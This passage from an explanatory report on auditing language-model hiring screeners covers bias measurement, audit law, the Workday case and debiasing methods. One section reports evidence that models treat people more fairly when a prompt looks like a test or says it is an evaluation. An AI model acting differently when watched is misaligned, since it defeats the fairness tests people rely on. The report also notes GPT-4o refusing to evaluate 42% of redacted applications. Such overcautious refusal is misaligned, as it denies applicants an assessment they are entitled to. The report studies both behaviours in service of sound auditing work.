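By the same formula, if 11% of pairs split, Karvonen and Marks could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more with their roughly 230 pairs per condition. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs on each model, enough to detect a gap of about 0.4 points in GPT-3.5-turbo.

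### When a stricter standard exposes an old bias

A stricter standard can widen a gap between groups even when the model's preference stays the same. For example, suppose the model gives each applicant a hidden score and interviews everyone above a cutoff. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0.2 in group A and 0 in group B. This bias is the same for every employer, and only the cutoff changes.

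| Cutoff | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.6% | 97.7% | 0.9 points | 0.50 |
| 0 | 57.9% | 50.0% | 7.9 points | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3 points | 0.47 |

The same bias produces a gap about nine times as large at a cutoff of 0 as at −2, where about 98% of applicants pass. At the strictest cutoff, the gap in percentage points is smaller than at 0, but applicants from group A are 58% more likely to get an interview.

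The log-odds of an interview rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). They stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where percentages can't differ by much. In the table, the gap in log-odds varies much less than the gap in percentage points, and it is no larger at the middle cutoff than at the lenient one. Comparing both columns keeps an experimenter from mistaking the 7.9-point gap for a new bias.

Karvonen and Marks's figures for Mistral Small 24B allow a rough check of how much stricter screening alone would widen a gap. Under the simple prompt, the model's interview rate was 87% and its racial gap was 1.9 points, which implies a bias of about 0.09 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve. With Meta's description, the interview rate fell to 40%, where the same bias would produce a gap of only 3.4 points. The actual gap was 11.6 points, so stricter screening would explain little of the increase.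 But the 1.9-point figure is uncertain. If the true gap under the simple prompt were 4 points, the same calculation would give a gap of about 7 points with Meta's description.

With some models, the experimenter can measure a preference that hasn't yet changed any decision. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so the experimenter can calculate the log-odds of "Yes", log(P(Yes) / P(No)), for each application. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also uses this measure. If the probability of "Yes" is 99% under one name and 97% under another, the answer is almost always "Yes" for both, but the log-odds differ by 1.1.

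Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. They are also less useful when the model reasons before answering, because the written reasoning has often settled the answer before the model gives it. Employers also act on the model's decisions, which may show a different bias from the probabilities. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that the pronouns models chose tended to show more gender bias than the underlying probabilities. This can happen because a model that always writes the more likely word turns a 51% preference into a 100% one. It is therefore best to report both the probabilities and the decisions.

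A score out of 100 is a simpler alternative. It also lets the experimenter hold strictness constant by counting the top 30% of applicants in each version as interviewed. If the gap still grows, a lower interview rate can't be the cause.

### Repeated runs, names and wording

Setting a model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, doesn't guarantee identical answers. Suppose a model would interview an applicant 60% of the time under the group A name and 50% under the group B name. If the experimenter runs each application once, only the group A version gets an interview 30% of the time, and only the group B version does 20% of the time. The average over many pairs still shows the 10-point advantage, but the random variation widens the interval.

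Two runs of every prompt are enough to estimate this noise. Extra requests are usually better used on new résumés, which average out differences between applicants as well as the noise.

Each group also needs many names. If Todd Baker is the only name used for White men, the experimenter can't separate the effect of race from the effect of that name. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each combination of race and gender and put no name on more than 12 résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 40 names in all, but found that leaving out any one name changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

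The names also have to be spread evenly across the applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring test with new wording, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the scheme for assigning names had accidentally tied them to particular applications. Even under the original wording, the applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points, while those with White names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the apparent effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points.

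The result may also depend on how the data are analysed. Keita and colleagues recalculated their salary gaps in 48 ways, combining three rules for which answers to keep, four limits on very high salaries, two treatments of extreme values and two ways of grouping the data. The gap favoured men every time, for every model, role and racial group, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on these choices. But most of the 48 calculations use nearly the same answers to the same prompts, so they can't show whether a differently worded prompt would have produced a different gap.

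That requires new runs, because changing the wording of a prompt can change the result. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, a different anti-bias instruction changed Mistral's gap by more than 10 points, though Vohra and Ravikiran's two rewordings had no detectable effect. Formatting can matter too. Gemma-2 2B scored the stronger candidate higher in 29% of Chen and Xiao's pairs when the prompt was plain text, and in 58% when it was in the chat format the model was trained on. The hospital should therefore test the exact prompt and settings it plans to use, along with a few rewordings to see how much the result depends on the wording.

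### Many comparisons and missing gaps

Testing six descriptions, two traits and three models makes 36 comparisons. Even if all three models were fair, about two comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where each is the probability of a result at least that extreme if no gap existed. With 36 tests, the limit is 0.05 × 1/36 = 0.0014 for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/36 = 0.0028 for the second smallest, and so on. The largest p-value that is within its limit counts as a finding, along with all the smaller ones. Suppose the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.0020 and 0.0039, and the rest are above 0.05. The first three count as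 findings because the third is within its limit of 0.0042 and all the later ones exceed theirs.

Vohra and Ravikiran also had 36 planned comparisons, and none survived this correction. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092, which would have counted as a finding if it had been the only test. An experimenter can keep one comparison out of the correction by naming it as the main test in advance. For the hospital, the main test would be how much the racial gap changes when its own careers page replaces the neutral text.

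A test can fail to find a gap that exists. In one experiment with eight résumés, Keita and colleagues estimated that male names and pronouns raised GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates by $63. The interval ran from −$563 to $729, so a difference of several hundred dollars in either direction remained possible.

To show that a gap is negligible, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses the largest acceptable gap, and then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. For the bare prompt in the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.2 points, which rules out a gap of 2 points but not one of 1 point. If the true gap were zero, the experimenter would need about 3,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 1 point.

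Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for ratings at 0.090 points, the racial gap Lukk (2026) found in *FairFund-Bench* when models rated requests for financial help. Their hiring data ruled out a gap above 0.084 points. The hiring ratings may therefore slightly favor Black names, but by less than the gap Lukk found.

They also planted artificial gaps in their emergency-care rankings to test whether the analysis would detect them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. This kind of check shows how small a gap in the data the analysis can detect, but not whether the prompts would bring out a bias that the model has in real use.

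### The nine-metric suite of August 2026

Yashwant and colleagues provide a ready-made set of measures for software that ranks applicants. They invented 100 candidates for each of five jobs and made nine variants of every résumé, each changing some combination of gender, ethnic origin, age, address, languages and disability. They used an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that can be compared, to score how well each résumé matched the job.

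| Measure | What it captures | Pass mark | Results for the nine variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score change | Average change in the match score | At most 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.007 |
| Rank change | Average number of places moved, divided by 10 | At most 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.53 |
| Flip rate | Share of candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | At most 5% | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Retention | Share of the original top 10 who stay there | At least 80% | 84% to 92% |
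| Impact ratio | Retention divided by the neutral version's retention | At least 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Recall | Share of qualified candidates in the top 15 | At least 0.80 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Ranking quality | How close qualified candidates are to the top | At least 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Equal opportunity gap | Change in the share of qualified candidates in the top 15 | At most 0.10 | 0 to 0.04 |
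| Equalized odds gap | The larger of that change and the same change for unqualified candidates | At most 0.10 | 0 to 0.04 |

There were 90 results, including those for the neutral version. Of these, 86 passed, four fell into a middle band marked "investigate", and none failed. The suite combines these into a risk score of 1.5%, which it labels low.

The nine measures contain less information than they seem to. Flip rate, retention and impact ratio are the same measurement on three scales. If an average of 84% of the top 10 stays, 1.6 candidates leave and 1.6 enter, so 3.2 of the 100 candidates change status, which is a flip rate of 3.2%. The impact ratio always equals retention because the neutral version's retention is 100% by definition. The suite also applies McNemar's test to the numbers of candidates entering and leaving the top 10, but these are always equal because the list has a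 fixed length, so the test can never detect a difference.

A more serious problem is that the suite ranks each variant separately, so older women with a disability compete only with other older women with a disability. If the software subtracted 0.02 from all their scores, their order would stay the same, eight of the nine measures wouldn't change, and the ninth would still pass. In a real pool, the same penalty could push them below everyone else with a similar record. Ranking mixed pools, with half of the applicants from each group, would reveal the penalty.

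Other parts of the suite are worth copying. It includes both qualified and unqualified candidates, and it fixes the pass marks before anyone sees the results, so nobody can adjust them to get a better verdict. It also reports the size of an effect separately from its statistical significance. One variant's score change of 0.007 was significant even after correction but small enough to pass. Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the test only once and that anyone relying on such results would need repeated trials. The suite doesn't vary the employer, so the hospital would have to repeat it for each of the eight prompts.

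### Do models recognise bias tests?

If a model treats people more fairly when a prompt looks like a test, even a well-designed test will make the model seem fairer than it is. In Lukk's experiment, 14 models divided $10,000 between people asking for help with medical costs, rent or education. The average racial gap was $36 when the requests were identical apart from the names, and $121 when they also described different situations, with names balanced across the situations.

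Lukk's explanation is that the second format hides the purpose of the test. But an equal split is also the obvious answer when the requests are identical. When they differ, the model has to make a judgement, so a slight preference has more chance to affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found ties between applicants who differed only in a hobby, which supports this second explanation.

Gao and Kreiss changed the appearance of the test more directly. They gave six open-weight models a short description of a person, such as someone with a moustache, and measured which pronoun was likely to follow. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question, the models shifted from "he" towards "they". This resembles how people act when they know they're being watched, but asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the question. The researchers don't claim that the models have a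 separate internal state for tests.

The clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can change when it is told about a test comes from research outside hiring. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' values influence answers that should be neutral. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of an AI market crash to a user considering an investment in Anthropic, its developer, than to one considering OpenAI. Telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias, but most showed little sign of recognising the evaluation without being told.

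It is hard to measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose that option for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of similar comparisons with no demographic difference. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they identified a fairness test in 2% and 5% of cases, respectively. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that a question that reveals recognition well in one model can do no better than chance in another.

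Sending applications one at a time seems safest. In Vohra and Ravikiran's open-ended check, none of the models described an application sent on its own as a fairness test. The hospital could run the same check in a separate session for each of its eight prompts.

Recognition could also explain Karvonen and Marks's results, because a bare prompt may look like a bias test and a long careers page may make it look like ordinary work. Their anti-bias instructions weaken this explanation somewhat, because the instructions mentioned discrimination or race in both kinds of prompt. The neutral version can test the explanation, since 300 words about an office building should disguise a bias test about as well as 300 words about company culture. If the disguise causes the gap, the gap should appear with both texts.

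## Would the audits in use today detect such dependence?

A typical hiring audit compares the share of applicants from each group who advanced. It doesn't test invented applicants or vary the prompt. Such an audit can reveal a large gap at a single employer, but it can easily miss a gap that appears only when the prompt includes a particular employer description.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual benchmark comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. An impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact if chance is unlikely to explain it.

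Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the screening software passes 120 of the men and 45 of the women. The rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75. Overall, 55% of applicants pass, which gives a test statistic of

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 2.46.

This z is above the usual limit of 1.96, so the auditor would report adverse impact. The employer could still defend the practice as a business necessity. With the same rates but only 40 men and 20 women, z would be 1.10, and the auditor would not report adverse impact.

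The rule is lenient when most applicants pass. Karvonen and Marks's averages can be used to roughly calculate impact ratios for White-named applicants, who did worse in that experiment.

| Model and prompt | Interview rate | Racial gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, with Meta's description | 40% | 11.6 points | 0.75 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with Meta's description | 68% | 8.9 points | 0.88 |
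| GPT-4o, with Meta's description, reasoning and the selectivity rule | 20% | 4.6 points | 0.79 |

Claude passes even though its gap is almost twice as large as the one that puts GPT-4o below the 0.8 limit. Of the seven models that answered yes or no with Meta's description, only Mistral falls below the limit. Some leeway makes sense for real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups, but these résumés differed only in names and pronouns.

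An auditor also can't tell from selection rates why two groups differ. The hospital's experience-only rule from the earlier example has an impact ratio of 40 / 60 = 0.67, which an auditor would flag even though names had no effect. A rule of interviewing equal numbers of men and women has a ratio of 1, even though it treats men and women differently.

### How pooling hides a gap

A vendor whose model screens applicants for many employers, such as a supermarket and a bank, can combine their data into one audit.

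| Employer | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Bank | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.89 |

Group B does worse at both employers but better in the combined figures, because most of its members applied to the supermarket, which accepts a larger share of its applicants. Pooling can also make gaps in opposite directions cancel out, as averaging across occupations did in the Bocconi experiment.

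Something similar happened with real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which went through the vendor pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics researchers had previously pooled the company's results and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. The new analysis also found none in the pooled data, but it did find such differences when it examined each position separately.

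| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Applications that went to such positions | 25.87% (39,986) | 14.74% (115,317) |
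| Extra recommendations there at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Grouping the positions by broad occupation revealed the problem only in architecture and engineering. The percentages of positions are already corrected for false alarms. Without the correction, they would be 17.6% and 8.5%. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported theirs, so they expect the true extent of adverse impact to be greater.

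Pymetrics had applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. This was not a language model, and it received no résumé, name or employer description, so the figures don't show how large the gaps would be with a language model.

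The problem with pooling still applies to language models, because it doesn't depend on how the software makes decisions. An employer also influenced its pymetrics model mainly by choosing which employees the model would learn from, much as an employer influences a language model by describing itself. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built, yet adverse impact still appeared at some positions. The data include no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they can't show whether spurious dependence caused the gaps.

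Bommasani and colleagues also tracked applicants across several employers. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. One reason for the excess is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. In the data from the Kline, Rose and Walters field experiment, by contrast, rejection from every position was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent.

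Applying more widely would lower an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, people applying to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. No employer could discover this from its own records because, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out, individual firms can't fully observe their competitors' decisions.

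### What New York, Colorado and the EU require

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that rely heavily on an automated screening tool to have an independent auditor calculate its impact ratios by sex and race within the year before they use it. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

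The law does not require a separate test for each employer. A vendor may give the auditor data from many employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own example appears to merge all of that data. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool, and it doesn't need a new audit when it rewrites the prompt.

Many employers may not be doing even this much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The others may not have broken the law, because employers can decide that their software falls outside it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports daily penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found serious weaknesses in enforcement. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one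 case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further by requiring employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess a system's impact every year. It also called for a new assessment after a deliberate change that created a foreseeable new risk of discrimination. A new employer description could have counted as such a change. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the replacement starts on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new approach as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

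Human reviewers are unlikely to spot a bias hidden behind plausible reasons. Records could be more useful. If an employer keeps the exact prompt and model version, and the model is still available, an investigator can rerun the application under another name.

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that they apply to hiring systems by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

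The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, here the employer. A provider must examine its data for possible biases and test the system against metrics set in advance. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose. An employer description is arguably input data, which would make the employer responsible for the text it adds. An employer that builds its own screening system from a general-purpose model may also take on the provider's duties. The Act comes closer than the American laws to covering the prompt, but it doesn't explicitly require a test under each employer's description.

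### The federal retreat

The 1978 US federal guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. If each job has its own prompt and enough applicants, this analysis would at least reveal large gaps under that prompt. However, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, and the EEOC said that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

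Rescinding them would not repeal the law on disparate impact. The EEOC itself says it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Applicants could still sue, but with less official guidance to rely on and, since the executive order of April 2025, little prospect of federal help. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency, defends the existing law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* because the law's test is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires.

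The EEOC also voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report the race and sex of their workers each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026). These reports covered employees rather than applicants, so they couldn't have shown whether a screening model was biased, but they helped the agency decide which employers to investigate (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026).

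Some states are still increasing employers' responsibility. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The rule gives employers a reason to test their software but doesn't specify which test to run.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are trying to hold the software vendor responsible as well as the employers who use its tools. They allege that Workday's recommendation software disadvantages people by race, sex, age and disability. The court let the case proceed on the theory that a vendor can act as an employer's agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the judge did so partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

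In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the court refused in July 2026 to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's latest filings, from 10 November, which ask the judge to break up the age group and to reject nationwide groups for race, sex, age and disability claims. A hearing on both requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

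Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each customer decides whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the people in the age group. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. That comparison is weak evidence, because people who join such a case have probably had many rejections. Detecting an effect would require comparing rejection rates among similar applicants.

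Workday's point about configuration is stronger, and it also applies to audits. If a tool works differently for each customer, a pooled result can't show that it is fair for any particular customer. A ruling that each employer needs separate evidence would make group lawsuits harder, but it would also weaken a vendor's claim that one pooled audit is enough. If the court holds the vendor liable as an agent, vendors would have a strong reason to test their customers' configurations themselves.

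### Who could test the employer's prompt?

Up to three companies may influence a language model's screening decisions. A developer trains the model, a vendor builds it into hiring software, and an employer adds a job advertisement and a description of itself to the prompt. The developer can't anticipate what every employer will add. The vendor can rerun the full prompt thousands of times but may never have read the employer's text. The employer knows what it wrote but may not be able to see the rest of the prompt or submit invented applications.

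The vendor is therefore usually best placed to test across employer contexts. It could run paired applications whenever a customer adds a description or the developer changes the model. The employer would list the job's real requirements and take responsibility for that list. An outside auditor could check a sample of prompts from different customers.

Employers and vendors object to heavier testing partly because of the burden. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, called the requirements of Colorado's original law "onerous". The computing need not cost much. If each of the 32,000 requests in the hospital's test uses 2,500 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge, at $2 per million tokens, the total is $160. Staff time would cost more, because someone has to decide what each job requires and investigate any gap. That work is harder for a small company than for Meta.

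A second objection is that more tests produce more false alarms. A vendor with thousands of customers would need to apply a correction like the one in the pymetrics analysis and repeat tests before telling a customer to change anything.

Vendors also object to being blamed for their customers' choices. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, argues that the employer is ultimately in charge and that vendors could be falsely accused of causing disparate impact. That argument is a good reason not to blame a vendor for a manager's unlawful request. It is less persuasive when an ordinary careers page makes the model treat names differently, because the employer may have no way of knowing this.

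The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, opposes collecting workforce data partly because it may encourage employers to discriminate to improve their figures. Audits based on impact ratios could do the same, as when the hospital interviewed equal numbers of men and women. A paired test gives an employer less reason to discriminate, because the applications match and the goal is to treat them alike. It also doesn't require anyone to collect real applicants' race or age. In the Workday case, the company says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the available data didn't include it.

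Companies also have a legal reason to avoid looking for gaps, since evidence of adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation. pymetrics gave up any right to veto the findings when it shared its data with outside researchers, and Fortune (2026) then reported "stark racial disparities" in pymetrics' tools. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their work may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

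## Can unfair dependence be removed while tailoring is kept?

If an audit finds a gap between groups, closing it is not enough, because a model that rejects every applicant has no gap either. A good remedy would also let an employer description change the weight of a qualification where the job justifies it, and would leave the overall standard where the employer set it.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

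An anti-bias instruction is easy to add, and the first results were encouraging. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 descriptions of people in 70 decision scenarios, from job offers to work visas, and varied each person's age, race and gender. Without the instruction, the model favoured women, non-binary people and non-White people, and was less favourable to people over 60.

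These differences are in log-odds, so a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal and asking it to imagine a profile without any protected characteristics cut the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance only to 54%.

Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the instructions distorted the decisions, and found a correlation of about 92% with the original ones. This suggests that the model ranked cases in a similar order, but it doesn't rule out a change in strictness, because the correlation would still be perfect if an instruction made every answer less favourable by the same amount. The descriptions were also only a paragraph long, and the researchers warned that longer documents such as résumés might give different results. When Karvonen and Marks used résumés and real employer descriptions, gaps appeared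 despite the instructions.

Instructions can also fail with short prompts. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented applicants described by a name, a degree, years of experience and referrals. Their bias score, which runs from 0 (no variation) to 50, measures how much decisions vary when only the race suggested by the name changes.

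| Instruction | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: change in share hired | Llama: bias score | Llama: change in share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | – | 26.8 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 20.3 | −20 points | 1.8 | +30 points |
| Discrimination is illegal and unethical | 20.6 | −36 points | 1.3 | +30 points |
| It is very important that demographics do not influence the decision | 0.0 | −64 points | 0.6 | +30 points |

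Gemma's perfect score in the last row came from rejecting every applicant, and Llama's low scores came from accepting nearly all of them. An employer who looked only at the bias score would conclude that these instructions had worked.

Larger models behave less erratically, but instructions can still shift their decisions in unintended ways. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) adapted 65 of the 2023 scenarios and ran each one with eight combinations of race and gender, and once with neither. The version with neither gives the model's decision when that information is actually absent. The table shows the average distance from this blind answer, in log-odds.

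| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender stated, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy shown afterwards | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the advantage of some groups over others, and the redacted copy left no detectable advantage. But they all moved the answers further from the blind ones, often by making a "yes" more likely for everyone. Some of these shifts would not change a decision. For example, a fall of 3.85 in log-odds can take the chance of a "yes" from 99.9% to 96%. Still, an employer that adds such an instruction may change its hiring standard without realising it.

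### Removing names

The June 2026 study *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compared giving models an instruction with removing names from résumés. It used 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, 12 male and 12 female names, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 to 10, the same résumé scored 0.162 points higher with a female name than with a male one.

An instruction to disregard names and gender reduced this advantage by an estimated 0.023 points. The interval ran from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction may have removed up to about two fifths of the advantage, or none of it. The researchers tried only one wording.

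They then used software to replace each name with a placeholder. The advantage almost disappeared, as it had to, because the male and female versions were now identical. The small differences that remained were random variation between runs, which still gave 17% of the identical pairs different scores.

Removing the names didn't noticeably raise or lower scores overall, but GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications, apparently because the placeholder for the name triggered its safety filter. Hiring software that treated a refusal as a rejection would have turned those applicants away. A plain label such as "Applicant 17" might avoid the problem, but an employer should check for refusals before relying on any redaction tool.

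Removing names from résumés leaves the qualifications and the employer description in the prompt, so the model can still adapt to the job. Removing them may not close the gap between groups if other details in the résumé also signal a group.

### What an anonymous résumé still reveals

Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added one line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. When the prompt included Meta's description, the four open-weight models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory by up to 7.6 percentage points.

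The researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, but a college can signal prestige or academic focus as well as race. Their best evidence that race mattered comes from the editing method described below, which also shrank the gap between the colleges even though they built it from names in unrelated texts.

Less obvious details can also affect decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* created 4,000 versions of 100 résumés for Singapore, leaving out names but including languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities typical of different groups. The 18 models could often infer the applicant's ethnicity and gender from these details, and they favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for an explanation may have increased the bias, whereas reasoning had reduced the gaps with Meta's description.

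The more details an employer removes from an application, the less information the model has for tailoring its decision. An employer could delete hobbies from most applications without losing much, but speaking Mandarin may be essential for a job with Chinese clients, and deleting a college may also delete the applicant's degree. Descriptive wording is even harder to remove, and it accounted for much of the gender gap in the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues.

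### Editing the model's internal activity

Another approach changes how the model processes the résumé and leaves the text intact. At each layer, a model represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Some concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing to neutralise the directions associated with race and gender.

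The first step is to run the model on texts about White people and Black people and average the activations for each group. Call these averages r₊ and r₋. The next step is to subtract one from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers that vary widely don't dominate:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / σ

Dividing d by its length gives the direction u, which has length 1. The product v · u then shows how far along this direction an activation v lies. The neutral point is halfway between the two groups:

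b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

Finally, the edit moves every activation to that point along u and changes nothing at right angles to it:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (6, 6) for White people and (0, 2) for Black people. The difference is (6, 4). With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the scaled difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 8.4 and 1.6 along u, and the midpoint is b = 5.

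Now take a résumé that produces (7, 6) under a White name and (4, 2) under a Black name. These activations lie at 9 and 4 along u, so the edit moves the first back by 4 and the second forward by 1:

(7, 6) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 2.8)

(4, 2) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 2.8)

The rest of the model now receives the same numbers under both names. This exact match depends on the original activations having differed only along u. The group averages also differ in other directions, so the edit reduces the distance between them from 7.2 to 2.4 but doesn't eliminate it.

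The edit can also weaken useful information. If a credential shifts the activation by (1, 0), part of that shift lies along u. The edit removes that part and leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is 80% as long as the original shift. The model might then give the credential less weight for every applicant.

Karvonen and Marks corrected for race and gender together, at every layer and for every word fragment. They moved activations to the midpoint because removing the component along u (setting b to zero) had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

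### What editing achieved

Editing reduced the gaps in all four open-weight models to under 2.5 points, and usually to under 1 point. This held for Meta's description, for General Motors' description with the selectivity rule, and for the college test. The directions came from short invented scenarios, so the edit also worked on a kind of text that wasn't used to build it.

They checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, and by comparing average interview rates.

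| Model | MMLU score | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

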